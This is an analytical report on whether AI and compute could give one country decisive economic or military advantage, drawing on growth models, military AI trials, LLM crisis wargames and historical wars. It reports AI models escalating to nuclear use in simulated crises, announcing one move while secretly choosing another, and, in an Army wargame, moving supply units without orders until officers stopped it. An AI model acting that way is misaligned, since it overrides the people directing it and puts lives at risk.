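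A follower may not have these options, since China has much less power over America's chip supply than America has over China's. The equations also leave out allies, war and trade in goods.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from a simpler growth equation. Today, economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. Once AI can do both mental and physical work, an economy can turn output into more labor, which produces more output, so its growth rate may rise with its size. If growth is proportional to output, then

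*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* is a constant. The denominator reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*kY*₀), and output becomes infinite. By then, an economy that began half as large has merely doubled. Physical limits would stop real growth long before that, but the leader could already have nearly all the world's output.

Trade weakens this conclusion, because countries that trade freely grow as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States and its allies already have that share, and Forethought thinks a lead in AI could allow the United States to reach it alone.

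Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought imagines a break in trade that temporarily cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of what remained, and at very high growth rates it might recover within a few years or less.

Forethought finds copying the hardest objection to answer. A follower can learn from a published result, distill an AI model it rents, or take apart a robot it has bought. American companies would also compete to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. If a German factory uses an American AI system to learn how to build robots, the robots and much of the know-how end up in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

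A single company would have an even harder time. In Forethought's example, a company acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories and has nine months before rivals match its AI. To overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion, it would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AI reaches human level, though according to a later note, faster doubling is more plausible after a burst of AI-driven software progress.

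### A follower that stays ten years behind

The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has published an economic model in which even very fast growth leaves a limited gap. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, assumes that poorer countries automate the same jobs as rich ones, a fixed number of years later. While growth is speeding up in the rich countries, the income gap widens. Once both groups have received the full increase in growth, it stops widening, and the delay has made the poorer countries' income lower by a factor of

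*e*^(increase in growth × delay).

In the central case, AI raises growth by 16 percentage points a year and the delay is 10 years, so the gap is a factor of *e*^1.6, or about 5. With the same increase in growth, a hundredfold gap would need a delay of 29 years.

The poor country automates the job later because the machine costs more there relative to labor. If it costs ten times as much, and machine costs halve every three years, the delay is about ten years. If AI progress made machine costs halve every year, the delay would shrink to 3.3 years and the factor to 1.7. In Sytsma's equations, by contrast, faster self-improvement by the leader widens the gap. The two models differ on whether the follower catches up faster when the leader progresses faster.

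*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) models a follower that closes a fixed fraction of its remaining distance to the frontier each year. If the frontier grows at rate *g* and the follower closes a fraction *r*, the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's settles at 1 + *g*/*r*. With *r* at 14 percent, the leader ends up 1.14 times as advanced as the follower if the frontier grows 2 percent a year, and 2.3 times if it grows 18 percent. That ratio keeps rising only if frontier growth keeps accelerating or copying slows down. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies an AI race with a follower six months behind, the speed of copying also determines how long the follower takes to catch up.

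A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that copying would slow down once AI systems do all the research, because no human researchers would be left to leak secrets or sell them to spies, and a more advanced AI project would be harder to hack. This is plausible for secrets that stay inside a data center, but less so for products, since a leader must sell or use its technology to get rich from it.

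### How fast technologies have spread

Past technologies give some idea of how quickly countries normally copy one another. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) uses work by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri on 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after. Adoption delays have been shrinking, but the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use technologies has been growing.

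That second gap can last a long time. In 1800 income per person in Britain was about 5 times that in Mali, and today it is about 25 times. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the Coefficient Giving article, objected that many poor countries never fully adopted earlier technologies such as electricity, so assuming a fixed delay is too optimistic.

Other followers caught up. By 2022, income per person had reached about $47,000 in Japan and South Korea, against $52,000 in the United States, according to Forethought's figures. Britain's lead in machinery also eroded, though it tried to keep the technology at home. The countries that caught up had the skills and factories to use what they copied, and China, the rival that matters most for claims of American dominance, has plenty of both. If China were one year behind and AI raised growth by 16 percentage points, the income gap would be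 17 percent under Latham-Proença's formula.

Sytsma's evidence on how technology spreads is less direct. Sytsma bases the range for deployment on smartphones, which took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent of users. That figure describes people in one country buying a finished product, while a rival state may have to build its own. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) finds that AI invention has spread to fewer places than other invention in both countries, which is a small reason to expect slower copying of AI. But patents record where people invent things, and a city with no AI patents can still use AI.

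Sytsma thinks even fast copying has a limit, because efficiency gains like DeepSeek's can narrow the gap in AI models but don't close the gap in infrastructure.

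## Experiments with simulated wars, simulated people and machines trained in simulators

Economists have to assume in their models how much AI improves a planner's decisions. Experiments can measure the improvement, but only if researchers can tell afterwards which plan was better. With a racing drone, they can easily check whether it flew through the gates without hitting one. Judging plans for a war over Taiwan is nearly impossible, so researchers instead measure things like how fast officers produce plans or how often AI models choose the same actions as human experts. The results are therefore much more convincing for machines and board games than for wars.

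### Games with hidden pieces

In the board game Stratego, players can see where the enemy's pieces stand but not which piece is which. A program can't simply play out the possible continuations from the current position, as it would in chess, because part of that position is hidden. Earlier projects spent heavily on the game and still fell short of the best human players. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that plays far better than any person and cost only a few thousand dollars.

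The Stratego program Ataraxos learned by playing 163 million games against itself. A separate neural network estimates the identity of each hidden piece, so the program can search only the likely positions. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4 against the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer.

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players can't see most of the map and must act in real time. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for seven days on four graphics chips. It beat the two strongest human players 189 to 67 and 32 to 18, so they still won about 26 percent and 36 percent of their games against it.

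Hidden information alone doesn't make planning by simulation fail. But in these games the simulator is the game itself, so its rules contain no errors, and each player's only goal is to win. Training took so little computing power that owning more chips than anyone else would hardly have helped.

### Drones and fighter aircraft

A program that controls a real machine has to cope with whatever its simulator left out. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich published a test of Swift, a racing drone that flies itself using an onboard camera. They first trained its control program in a simulator for 50 minutes on one desktop computer. They then flew the drone on the real track and measured how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones. They added those differences to the simulator and trained the program a little longer.

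Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting a gate, four from colliding with the opponent, and two from being slower. The humans coped better with surprises. They could carry on after a crash or when the lighting changed, and Swift had not trained for either.

*End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight* (2023), by Ferede and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, measured the sim-to-real gap by comparing two ways of controlling a racing drone. A neural network either commanded the motors itself or passed instructions to a conventional controller. Direct control was 1.39 seconds faster in the simulator but only 0.17 seconds faster in flight, so about 88 percent of the advantage disappeared. Some of that loss is probably the optimizer's curse, since training rewards anything that works in the simulator,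 including behavior that exploits the simulator's errors.

In 2020 an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5 to 0 in a simulated dogfight run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The simulator gave the AI the other aircraft's exact position, which a real pilot often doesn't have. DARPA later put AI pilots into the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, and in 2023 flew it against an F-16 with a human pilot. Over 21 test flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. DARPA didn't publish who won, so outsiders can't tell how much of the AI's advantage in the simulator carried over to real flight.

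In all of these projects, the physics was mostly known, and engineers found and corrected errors through repeated flights rather than more computing. A hobbyist could afford the computer that trained Swift.

### Planning aids for military staffs

The US Air Force ran three experiments in 2025 called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the second, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build software that chooses weapons for targets. Air Force crews then chose weapons for targets with and without the software.

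Accounts of the result differ. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude says the software produced 10 options in about 8 seconds, while people produced 3 in 16 minutes. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software produced 30 times as many options as people, and that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The accounts may differ because the general described a typical run and the press release gave the total output.

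According to the press release, the software was about as accurate as people. Some of its options were useless, though, such as one General Claude described, which assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. Only 70 percent of one tool's recommendations were valid, but a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent.

Generating options this quickly leaves more work for whoever checks them. If the software produces 6,000 options in an hour and 30 percent are bad, an officer who spends a minute on each option needs 100 hours to find all 1,800 bad ones. In practice the software would have to rank its options and show the officer only a few. The officer would then depend on that ranking, and none of the published figures measure how reliable it is.

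The third experiment asked for complete courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software needed less than a minute and people about 19 minutes. The best software produced plans that were 97 percent viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent for people. This comparison favors the software because it sets the best tools against typical human performance. The simulation also left out most weather, which had caused bad options in the second experiment. Organizers added some by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed.

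The US Army ran a more ambitious experiment at its Command and General Staff College in November 2025. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) describes 32 officers planning a campaign in the Indo-Pacific and then testing it in a wargame, a structured contest in which people or programs play the sides of a conflict. The officers entered each unit's task and location in a spreadsheet. An AI model, given military doctrine and tables of missile hit probabilities, worked out the losses, remaining fuel and new positions. The officers checked the result in about a minute, then moved on to the next turn.

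The two AI-assisted groups completed nine turns in less than three hours, while groups without AI completed one or two. Small Wars Journal calls this a fivefold gain. If nine is the total for both groups, as the wording suggests, each completed four or five turns, and the gain was between about 2 and 4.5 times. The article also wrongly treats the nine turns as equivalent to 900, on the grounds that the AI model made hundreds of random repetitions within each turn. Repeating a turn with different dice rolls shows how much luck matters, but it doesn't explore later moves or correct an error in the missile tables.

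On the sixth turn, the AI model identified a fuel shortage that the supply planners had missed. But it underestimated enemy missile attacks until officers raised the attacks' strength, and officers had to stop it from moving supply units without orders. Nobody published a count of such errors. The article was written by instructors and students who took part in the exercise and want the whole college to adopt it. The other account, Hauck's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (2026), comes from the college's press office.

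*From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a wargame that NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held on November 28, 2025. When AI models played the whole game alone, they told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. When they helped human players, they were better at explaining the rules than at applying them. Rewriting the rules in a more structured format helped considerably. The center gives no numbers, but its result fits the Army's experience that the AI model needed standard tables and fixed formats to be useful.

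| Trial | With AI | Staff without AI | Errors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 10 options in 8 seconds | 3 options in 16 minutes | as accurate as people overall; 30% invalid for one tool |
| DASH 3 | under 1 minute per set of options | about 19 minutes | 3% not viable for the best tools, against 52% for people |
| Army staff college | nine turns in under 3 hours | one or two turns | officers made repeated corrections, no rate published |
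| NATO | no timings published | no comparison published | critical rule errors when AI played alone |

The speed gains are probably real because they are so large, even though every figure comes from an organization that wants the tools to succeed. None of the four trials tested whether the faster side would win. A staff that plans in one minute instead of 19 can act first only if its orders, aircraft and fuel can also move that quickly.

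### AI players in crisis games

A planner also has to predict how the enemy will react. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built GenWar, has a second tool for this, SAGE. According to NextGen Defense, SAGE uses AI to play officials, policymakers and enemy fighters, and can run a wargame with no human players. If such players behaved like real leaders, a government with many chips could replay a crisis thousands of times and learn which moves lead to war.

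Early tests gave little reason to expect that. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had AI models govern eight imaginary nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Another AI model determined the consequences. All five models tested as governments escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes even when the game began without a conflict. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

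In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, respond to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. They then had three AI models simulate teams facing the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4, a more capable model, did so for only 10, and GPT-4o for 9.

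The simulated teams also discussed the crisis in what the researchers call "a farcical harmony." Telling the AI models that every player was a pacifist, or that every player was an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to their decisions. This is a serious weakness for planners, who need to know how a particular leader will behave.

All of those AI models are now obsolete. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer ones in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

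Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No player chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing badly. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the rules occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents.

The deadline affected who won more than the choice of AI model did. Against the other two models, Claude won all six games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack just before the deadline. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack on that turn, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through on threats. That record had predicted GPT-5.2's behavior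 well until the approaching deadline left it with nothing to lose.

The rules of Payne's games may account for much of the violence. Every game had a winner, even if it ended in nuclear strikes, so a losing player could gain by launching them. In a real crisis, both countries would probably lose. Payne also points out that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the rest of the story. The sample was also small, at 21 games.

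League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, tested this more directly. They put two nuclear-armed AI players into a border crisis and let them set their own goals. The players avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times, and the players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the experiment doesn't prove that goals were the cause. It does show that a planner could get peace or nuclear war from the same simulator by changing one instruction.

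The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used single questions instead of a game. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI asked eight AI models for advice in 151 situations, varying the wording and the country in the leading role. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the questions on escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons more than 1.9 percent of the time, far below the rates in Payne's games.

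All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Even a fairly consistent AI model could score this low, since one that gives its preferred answer 85 percent of the time will give it five times in a row only about 44 percent of the time (0.85^5 ≈ 0.44). But a planner still has to ask many times to learn what an AI model tends to recommend. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some AI models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

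Running a simulated war many times can measure an AI model's habits very precisely, but the real enemy may behave differently. Seven of the eight AI models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That could reflect sound knowledge of North Korea's position or a stereotype from the news, and more runs wouldn't show which. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that in open-ended games, where a language model both plays the sides and decides what their actions achieve, an error in its picture of war can affect both the moves and their results. Matlin argues that nobody should base plans or policy on such games without an auditable case that they are safe to use, and that for now they should be used to expose the failings of AI advisers.

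### Simulated survey respondents

Governments and companies also want to predict how the public will respond, and researchers can check such predictions against people's real answers. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave each transcript to an AI model and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. The model got about 69 percent of the answers right. The people repeated only about 81 percent of their own answers two weeks later, so the researchers called the model 85 percent as accurate as the person (69 ÷ 81).

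Later studies use the term *digital twin* for an AI model that imitates a particular person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset for building them, with answers from over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions each. In classic psychology experiments, the twins reproduced 6 of 10 effects found by comparing separate groups of people, and 2 of 5 found by comparing each person's own answers.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), from a group based at Columbia University, put those twins through a much harder test. The people behind the twins took part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, from sharing news articles to applying for jobs, and the twins answered the same questions. The twins were 74.8 percent accurate, measured by how close each answer came to the person's own on the available scale. Random answers scored 62.9 percent, and an AI model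 that knew nothing about the person scored 73.4 percent. Adding hundreds of facts about someone therefore improved accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points.

The correlation between twins and people averaged 0.20, so the twins captured about 4 percent of the variation between people (0.20² = 0.04). Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. Nearly everyone prefers a holiday to a dental appointment, for example, and a twin that predicts this will correlate well with almost anybody across questions. It may still fail to predict which of two people is more likely to take the holiday.

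Averages are easier to predict than individual answers because individual errors partly cancel. If each twin's answer is wrong by about one standard deviation in a random direction, the average of 1,000 twins is wrong by only about 0.03 standard deviations (1 ÷ √1000). Errors that all the twins share don't cancel, so if the AI model behind them is more liberal or more logical than the public, the average will be too.

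In the Columbia study, the twins' shared errors put their average answer 0.35 standard deviations away from the human average. A random survey of *n* people has a typical error of 1/√*n* standard deviations, so the twins were about as accurate as a survey of eight people (1 ÷ 0.35² ≈ 8). A holder with enough chips to simulate everyone in the country would learn no more about the average than it could by surveying eight people.

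Some of the shared errors would be dangerous in a plan. In one test from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, the twins always chose the option that maximized their chance of winning, while real people chose it only about 30 percent of the time. A planner who practiced against such twins would prepare for opponents far more logical than the real ones. Twins may improve, since these were built simply by giving a general AI model a person's earlier answers. That would require better data about people or better training, because averaging more copies doesn't remove a bias they share.

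### Forecasts of world events

AI systems do much better at forecasting news events, where they can use everything people have written about the subject. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares them with professional human forecasters on questions that nobody can answer yet. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier. In September 2026, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before.

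These results are strong because the answers didn't exist when the forecasters replied, so no AI model could have memorized them. But this kind of evidence goes out of date quickly, and AI forecasters may be clearly ahead by the next comparison. For now, an AI that ties with ten skilled people gives a government little that it couldn't get by hiring ten such people, except speed and volume.

Forecasters in a Metaculus contest might estimate the chance that a government will withdraw its troops this summer. They don't influence the events, and nobody changes course to prove them wrong. A planner wants to know whether the government will withdraw *if* threatened, and must expect it to conceal its intentions. Contests can't easily score such forecasts, because the government is either threatened or not, and no one sees what it would have done otherwise. In Payne's games, threats provoked escalation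 more often than they made the opponent back down, but no one can check whether real governments would respond the same way.

### Experiments that varied compute

One way to test whether more compute makes a better planner is to vary how much the same planner gets. Board games provide the clearest case. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs with different amounts of compute to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A program needed about twice as much compute as its opponent to win two-thirds of the games, or odds of 2 to 1. If the odds stay proportional to compute, a ninefold lead gives odds of 9 to 1, or a win in 90 percent of games.

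That is far better than the 65 percent in the earlier example, where a planner tests nine times as many plans in an imperfect simulator. The difference makes sense because a Hex program has the exact rules and benefits from extra compute at every move. Even in Hex, extra compute stopped helping once a program played perfectly, which took less compute on smaller boards. A better method can also matter more than a bigger budget. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, reports that the Stratego program outperformed more expensive ones.

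There is no comparable measurement for military planning. The published results of the DASH, Army and NATO trials compare AI with people, or one version of the rules with another, but not the same AI system at different levels of compute. The crisis games come slightly closer, because Lamparth and colleagues varied the length of the discussion between simulated team members, and a longer discussion takes more computing. Having the AI model simulate a discussion, instead of stating the team's decision directly, changed how aggressive the decisions were. But the game had no correct answers, so the researchers couldn't say whether either set of decisions was better.

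A US Marine Corps tournament scheduled for December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027 could help to fill this gap. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that service members will play a commercial wargame with drone swarms and aircraft carrier groups against an AI system from the company Strategy Robot. The system plans using game theory and adapts during the game. The announcement doesn't mention varying the system's compute. If the organizers gave it ten seconds per decision in some games and ten minutes in others, they would have the first public measurement of how much extra compute helps against human officers who are trying to win.

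## The record of wars: superior computing, weapons and forecasts in practice

Unlike tournaments, in which officers can't lose a real city or army, wars test every step from having better tools to securing an outcome the loser can't reverse. But there are few wars to study, and each outcome has many causes. If the side with a large technological lead got what it wanted in three wars out of five, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 15 to 95 percent.

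The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft compiled a larger sample of wars since 1800 in which one side had far more people and soldiers than the other. The stronger side won about 70 percent of them, but only about half of those since 1950. Individual wars are more useful for studying causes, but the famous ones are a biased sample because historians write more books about forecasts that failed than about those that came true.

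### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, but for most of that time it had very few. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, counts 6 in 1945, 11 in 1946, 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. The Past's *The ultimate arms race* gives only 9, 13 and 50 for 1946 to 1948. Those numbers resemble midyear counts that the government declassified earlier, so the two series probably differ mainly because the bombs were counted at different times of year.

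Even the lower counts overstate how many bombs the United States could have used. In the spring of 1947 it probably had the parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. A year later only about 30 bombers could carry one. According to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the Army Air Forces had asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, about a month after Hiroshima, when there was material for one or two. The stockpile did not pass 123 until 1949, the year the American monopoly ended.

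Hardly anyone knew how small the U.S. nuclear stockpile was, and secrecy of this kind makes a threat more frightening until somebody ignores it. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that governed atomic energy. He complained that only a few officials could say whether the country had five bombs, 50 or 500.

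Stalin ignored the American atomic monopoly in June 1948, when Soviet forces closed the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade only after almost 11 months, during which an airlift kept the city supplied. The monopoly also hadn't stopped communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia that February. It may have discouraged a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin ever intended one.

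American officers doubted that atomic bombs would win a war. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity and kill as many as 2.7 million people, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. This was only a forecast, but the people who made it knew the real numbers and had no obvious reason to play down their own weapon.

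American policy makers at first expected the monopoly to last, according to a historical abstract quoted by the fact-checking site Lenz. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested a bomb, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos, had passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it closely. They still had to find the uranium and build the reactors, and without the spying they could probably have made a bomb a year or two later.

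By 1950 the United States had 369 bombs and the Soviet Union had 5, according to CNDP's *GLOBAL NUCLEAR STOCKPILES, 1945-2009*. That lead of 74 to 1 was much larger than any published estimate of the American lead over China in AI chips. China, which had no bombs, still sent its army against American troops in Korea that autumn.

### The Gulf War and a battle fought again by computer

The 1991 war against Iraq is the usual example of a decisive technological lead, and Aschenbrenner relies on it. In less than six weeks, a coalition of 795,000 troops destroyed an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands and lost 240 people. Biddle (1996) points out in *Victory Misunderstood* that this loss rate, fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, was less than a tenth of Israel's in its 1967 victory.

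Nobody had predicted it, although many of the country's leading scholars and defense analysts had made forecasts with the best methods available. The most accurate published forecast of casualties was about three times too high, most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were reportedly off by a factor of more than 200. The side with better weapons did far better than expected, which shows that planners don't always expect too much of technology.

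Stephen Biddle argues that weapons alone don't explain the coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War. The US Marines fought mainly with tanks from the 1960s, which lacked the Army's newest guns, armor and thermal sights (which detect heat and so can see through darkness and blowing sand), yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, American units with the newest tanks fight a practiced opponent that imitates a force with Soviet-designed T-72s, and the opponent almost always wins. Iraqi incompetence isn't a sufficient explanation either, since earlier armies had fought about as badly and still inflicted heavier losses on the winner.

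To separate the causes, Biddle used an unusually well-documented battle. On February 26, 1991, an American cavalry regiment met an Iraqi Republican Guard brigade near a map line called 73 Easting. Researchers later surveyed the battlefield, interviewed participants and reconstructed what each vehicle had done. Analysts then reran the battle in Janus, a combat simulator, changing a few things each time.

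They varied two Iraqi mistakes. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging the tanks into the ground, which revealed their positions and did not stop shells. Their outposts also failed to warn the main force, so many crews were out of their vehicles when the attack began.

| Change from the real battle | Remaining Iraqi mistakes | US vehicles lost, of about 68 |
|---|---|---|
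| none | both | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in | no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning | poor positions | about 2 |
| Iraqis dig in and get a warning | neither | almost 50 |
| US has no thermal sights | both | 16 |
| US has no thermal sights, Iraqis get a warning | poor positions | 39 |
| US has neither thermal sights nor control of the air | both | 40 |
| US units arrive strung out | both | more than 25 |

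The American force lost more than 70 percent of its vehicles, even with all its technology, when the enemy made neither mistake. When the enemy made either one, American losses fell back to five vehicles or fewer. Biddle concludes that advanced weapons mainly make an enemy's mistakes more damaging to it, and that they make much less difference when both sides are skilled.

Only the first row of the table can be checked against a real battle. Biddle (1997) also explains in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that Janus gives both sides American levels of skill unless an analyst adds mistakes. The loss of almost 50 vehicles therefore applies to a force with Iraqi equipment and American skill, not to the real Iraqi brigade with two faults corrected.

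Biddle wrote that commentary to answer four critics. One of them, Daryl Press, thought that either better weapons or better soldiers would have been enough for a rout. Press's evidence included a battle at Burqan, where Marines with older equipment defeated an Iraqi counterattack without losses. Biddle replied that defenders have often beaten off clumsy attacks with few losses, and that the remarkable thing in 1991 was how few losses the coalition suffered when it attacked prepared positions.

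Biddle is more convincing than Press about casualties. But a country seeking dominance needs to win, though not necessarily with almost no deaths, so Press's question is more relevant to decisive advantage. The coalition would very probably have won with older weapons too. Its victory was also limited, since Saddam Hussein remained in power for another 12 years.

Iraq was also an unusually convenient enemy. According to Rochlin and Demchak, critics complained that after the first few days in the air, the war looked more like a structured training exercise.

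### Millennium Challenge 2002

Eleven years later, the Pentagon held an exercise to test whether better information would let American forces defeat future enemies quickly. Millennium Challenge 2002 cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, some in the field and some at simulators. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) is based on interviews with most of the senior officials and on the official report.

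The scenario was set in 2007. The American side had a staff of 350, and its imaginary weapons included some that the Pentagon didn't expect to have until much later, such as an airborne laser. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led a staff of 90 who played a country resembling Iraq or Iran.

The Americans sent an ultimatum demanding surrender. Van Riper assumed an attack would follow and struck first. Missiles came from the shore, from commercial ships, and from aircraft flying low without using their radios, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The fleet's defenses could not keep up, and 19 ships sank, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper said it took five or ten minutes.

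The controllers refloated the ships and continued the exercise. Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to practice a landing and were available for only 36 hours. The controllers then forbade Van Riper to fire on the transport aircraft and told him to place his air defenses in the open, where the Americans could destroy them. He resigned as commander after six days, and the American side went on to achieve most of its goals.

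Van Riper called the exercise a sham. General Buck Kernan, who led the command that ran the exercise, had promised beforehand that the opposing force could win. Afterward he said winning had never been the point, and officials announced that the exercise had validated all 11 of its main concepts. The command later conceded in a 752-page report that the controllers had restricted the opposing force to the point where the ending was scripted.

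Zenko thinks the popular version relies too heavily on Van Riper, who distrusted the new concepts from the start, and that the conflicting demands on the exercise made trouble inevitable. It seems defensible to have refloated the ships, since the waiting troops would otherwise have learned nothing, but not to have presented the scripted victory as proof of the concepts. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, use the exercise to teach how not to run a wargame. Gary Anderson had been on Van Riper's team.

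The simulator and its controllers determined how many missiles got through, so the loss of 19 ships doesn't prove that a real fleet would have sunk. The exercise is better evidence about planning, because the American staff had far more people and better imaginary weapons, yet it didn't anticipate that the other side would attack first. The opposing side would have been hard to predict even for its own members. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), a declassified report, describes how the opposing commander and the diplomat playing the country's leader concealed their intentions from each other.

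An exercise the year before had a flaw that matters more for a first strike. The controllers told Van Riper that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles. The American commander had never known where they were, but the controllers assumed that future sensors would find them. A government that planned with such a simulator would conclude that it could disarm an enemy, and the results would not show that this had been assumed from the start.

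### The forecast that Kyiv would fall

In early 2022 American intelligence correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine, but it badly misjudged how the invasion would go. According to Fox News, General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, told lawmakers in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. The Intercept (2022) reports that intelligence reports predicted the city would fall within a week or two at most, and that the CIA was already planning to support a guerrilla war after a Russian victory. Instead, Russian forces withdrew from the area around Kyiv about five weeks after the invasion.

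Russia's leaders had made much the same forecast. Georgetown University (2024) attributes the failure to poor logistics, disorganized operations and stronger Ukrainian resistance than either Moscow or the West expected. The Washington Times (2022) reports that officials later told Congress they had misjudged both armies. The same agencies had made the opposite mistake in Afghanistan, overestimating the defending side. The government there collapsed in August 2021, much faster than they expected. A former intelligence officer told Fox News that this experience influenced the forecasts for Ukraine.

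Biddle warned in 1996 that forecasters who count weapons and compare their quality leave out how well armies use them. This omission led forecasters to overestimate coalition losses in the 1991 Gulf War, because the Iraqis fought worse than expected, and to overestimate Russia's strength in 2022. Faster computers would have helped only if someone had first found a way to measure the skill and determination of armies that had not yet fought each other.

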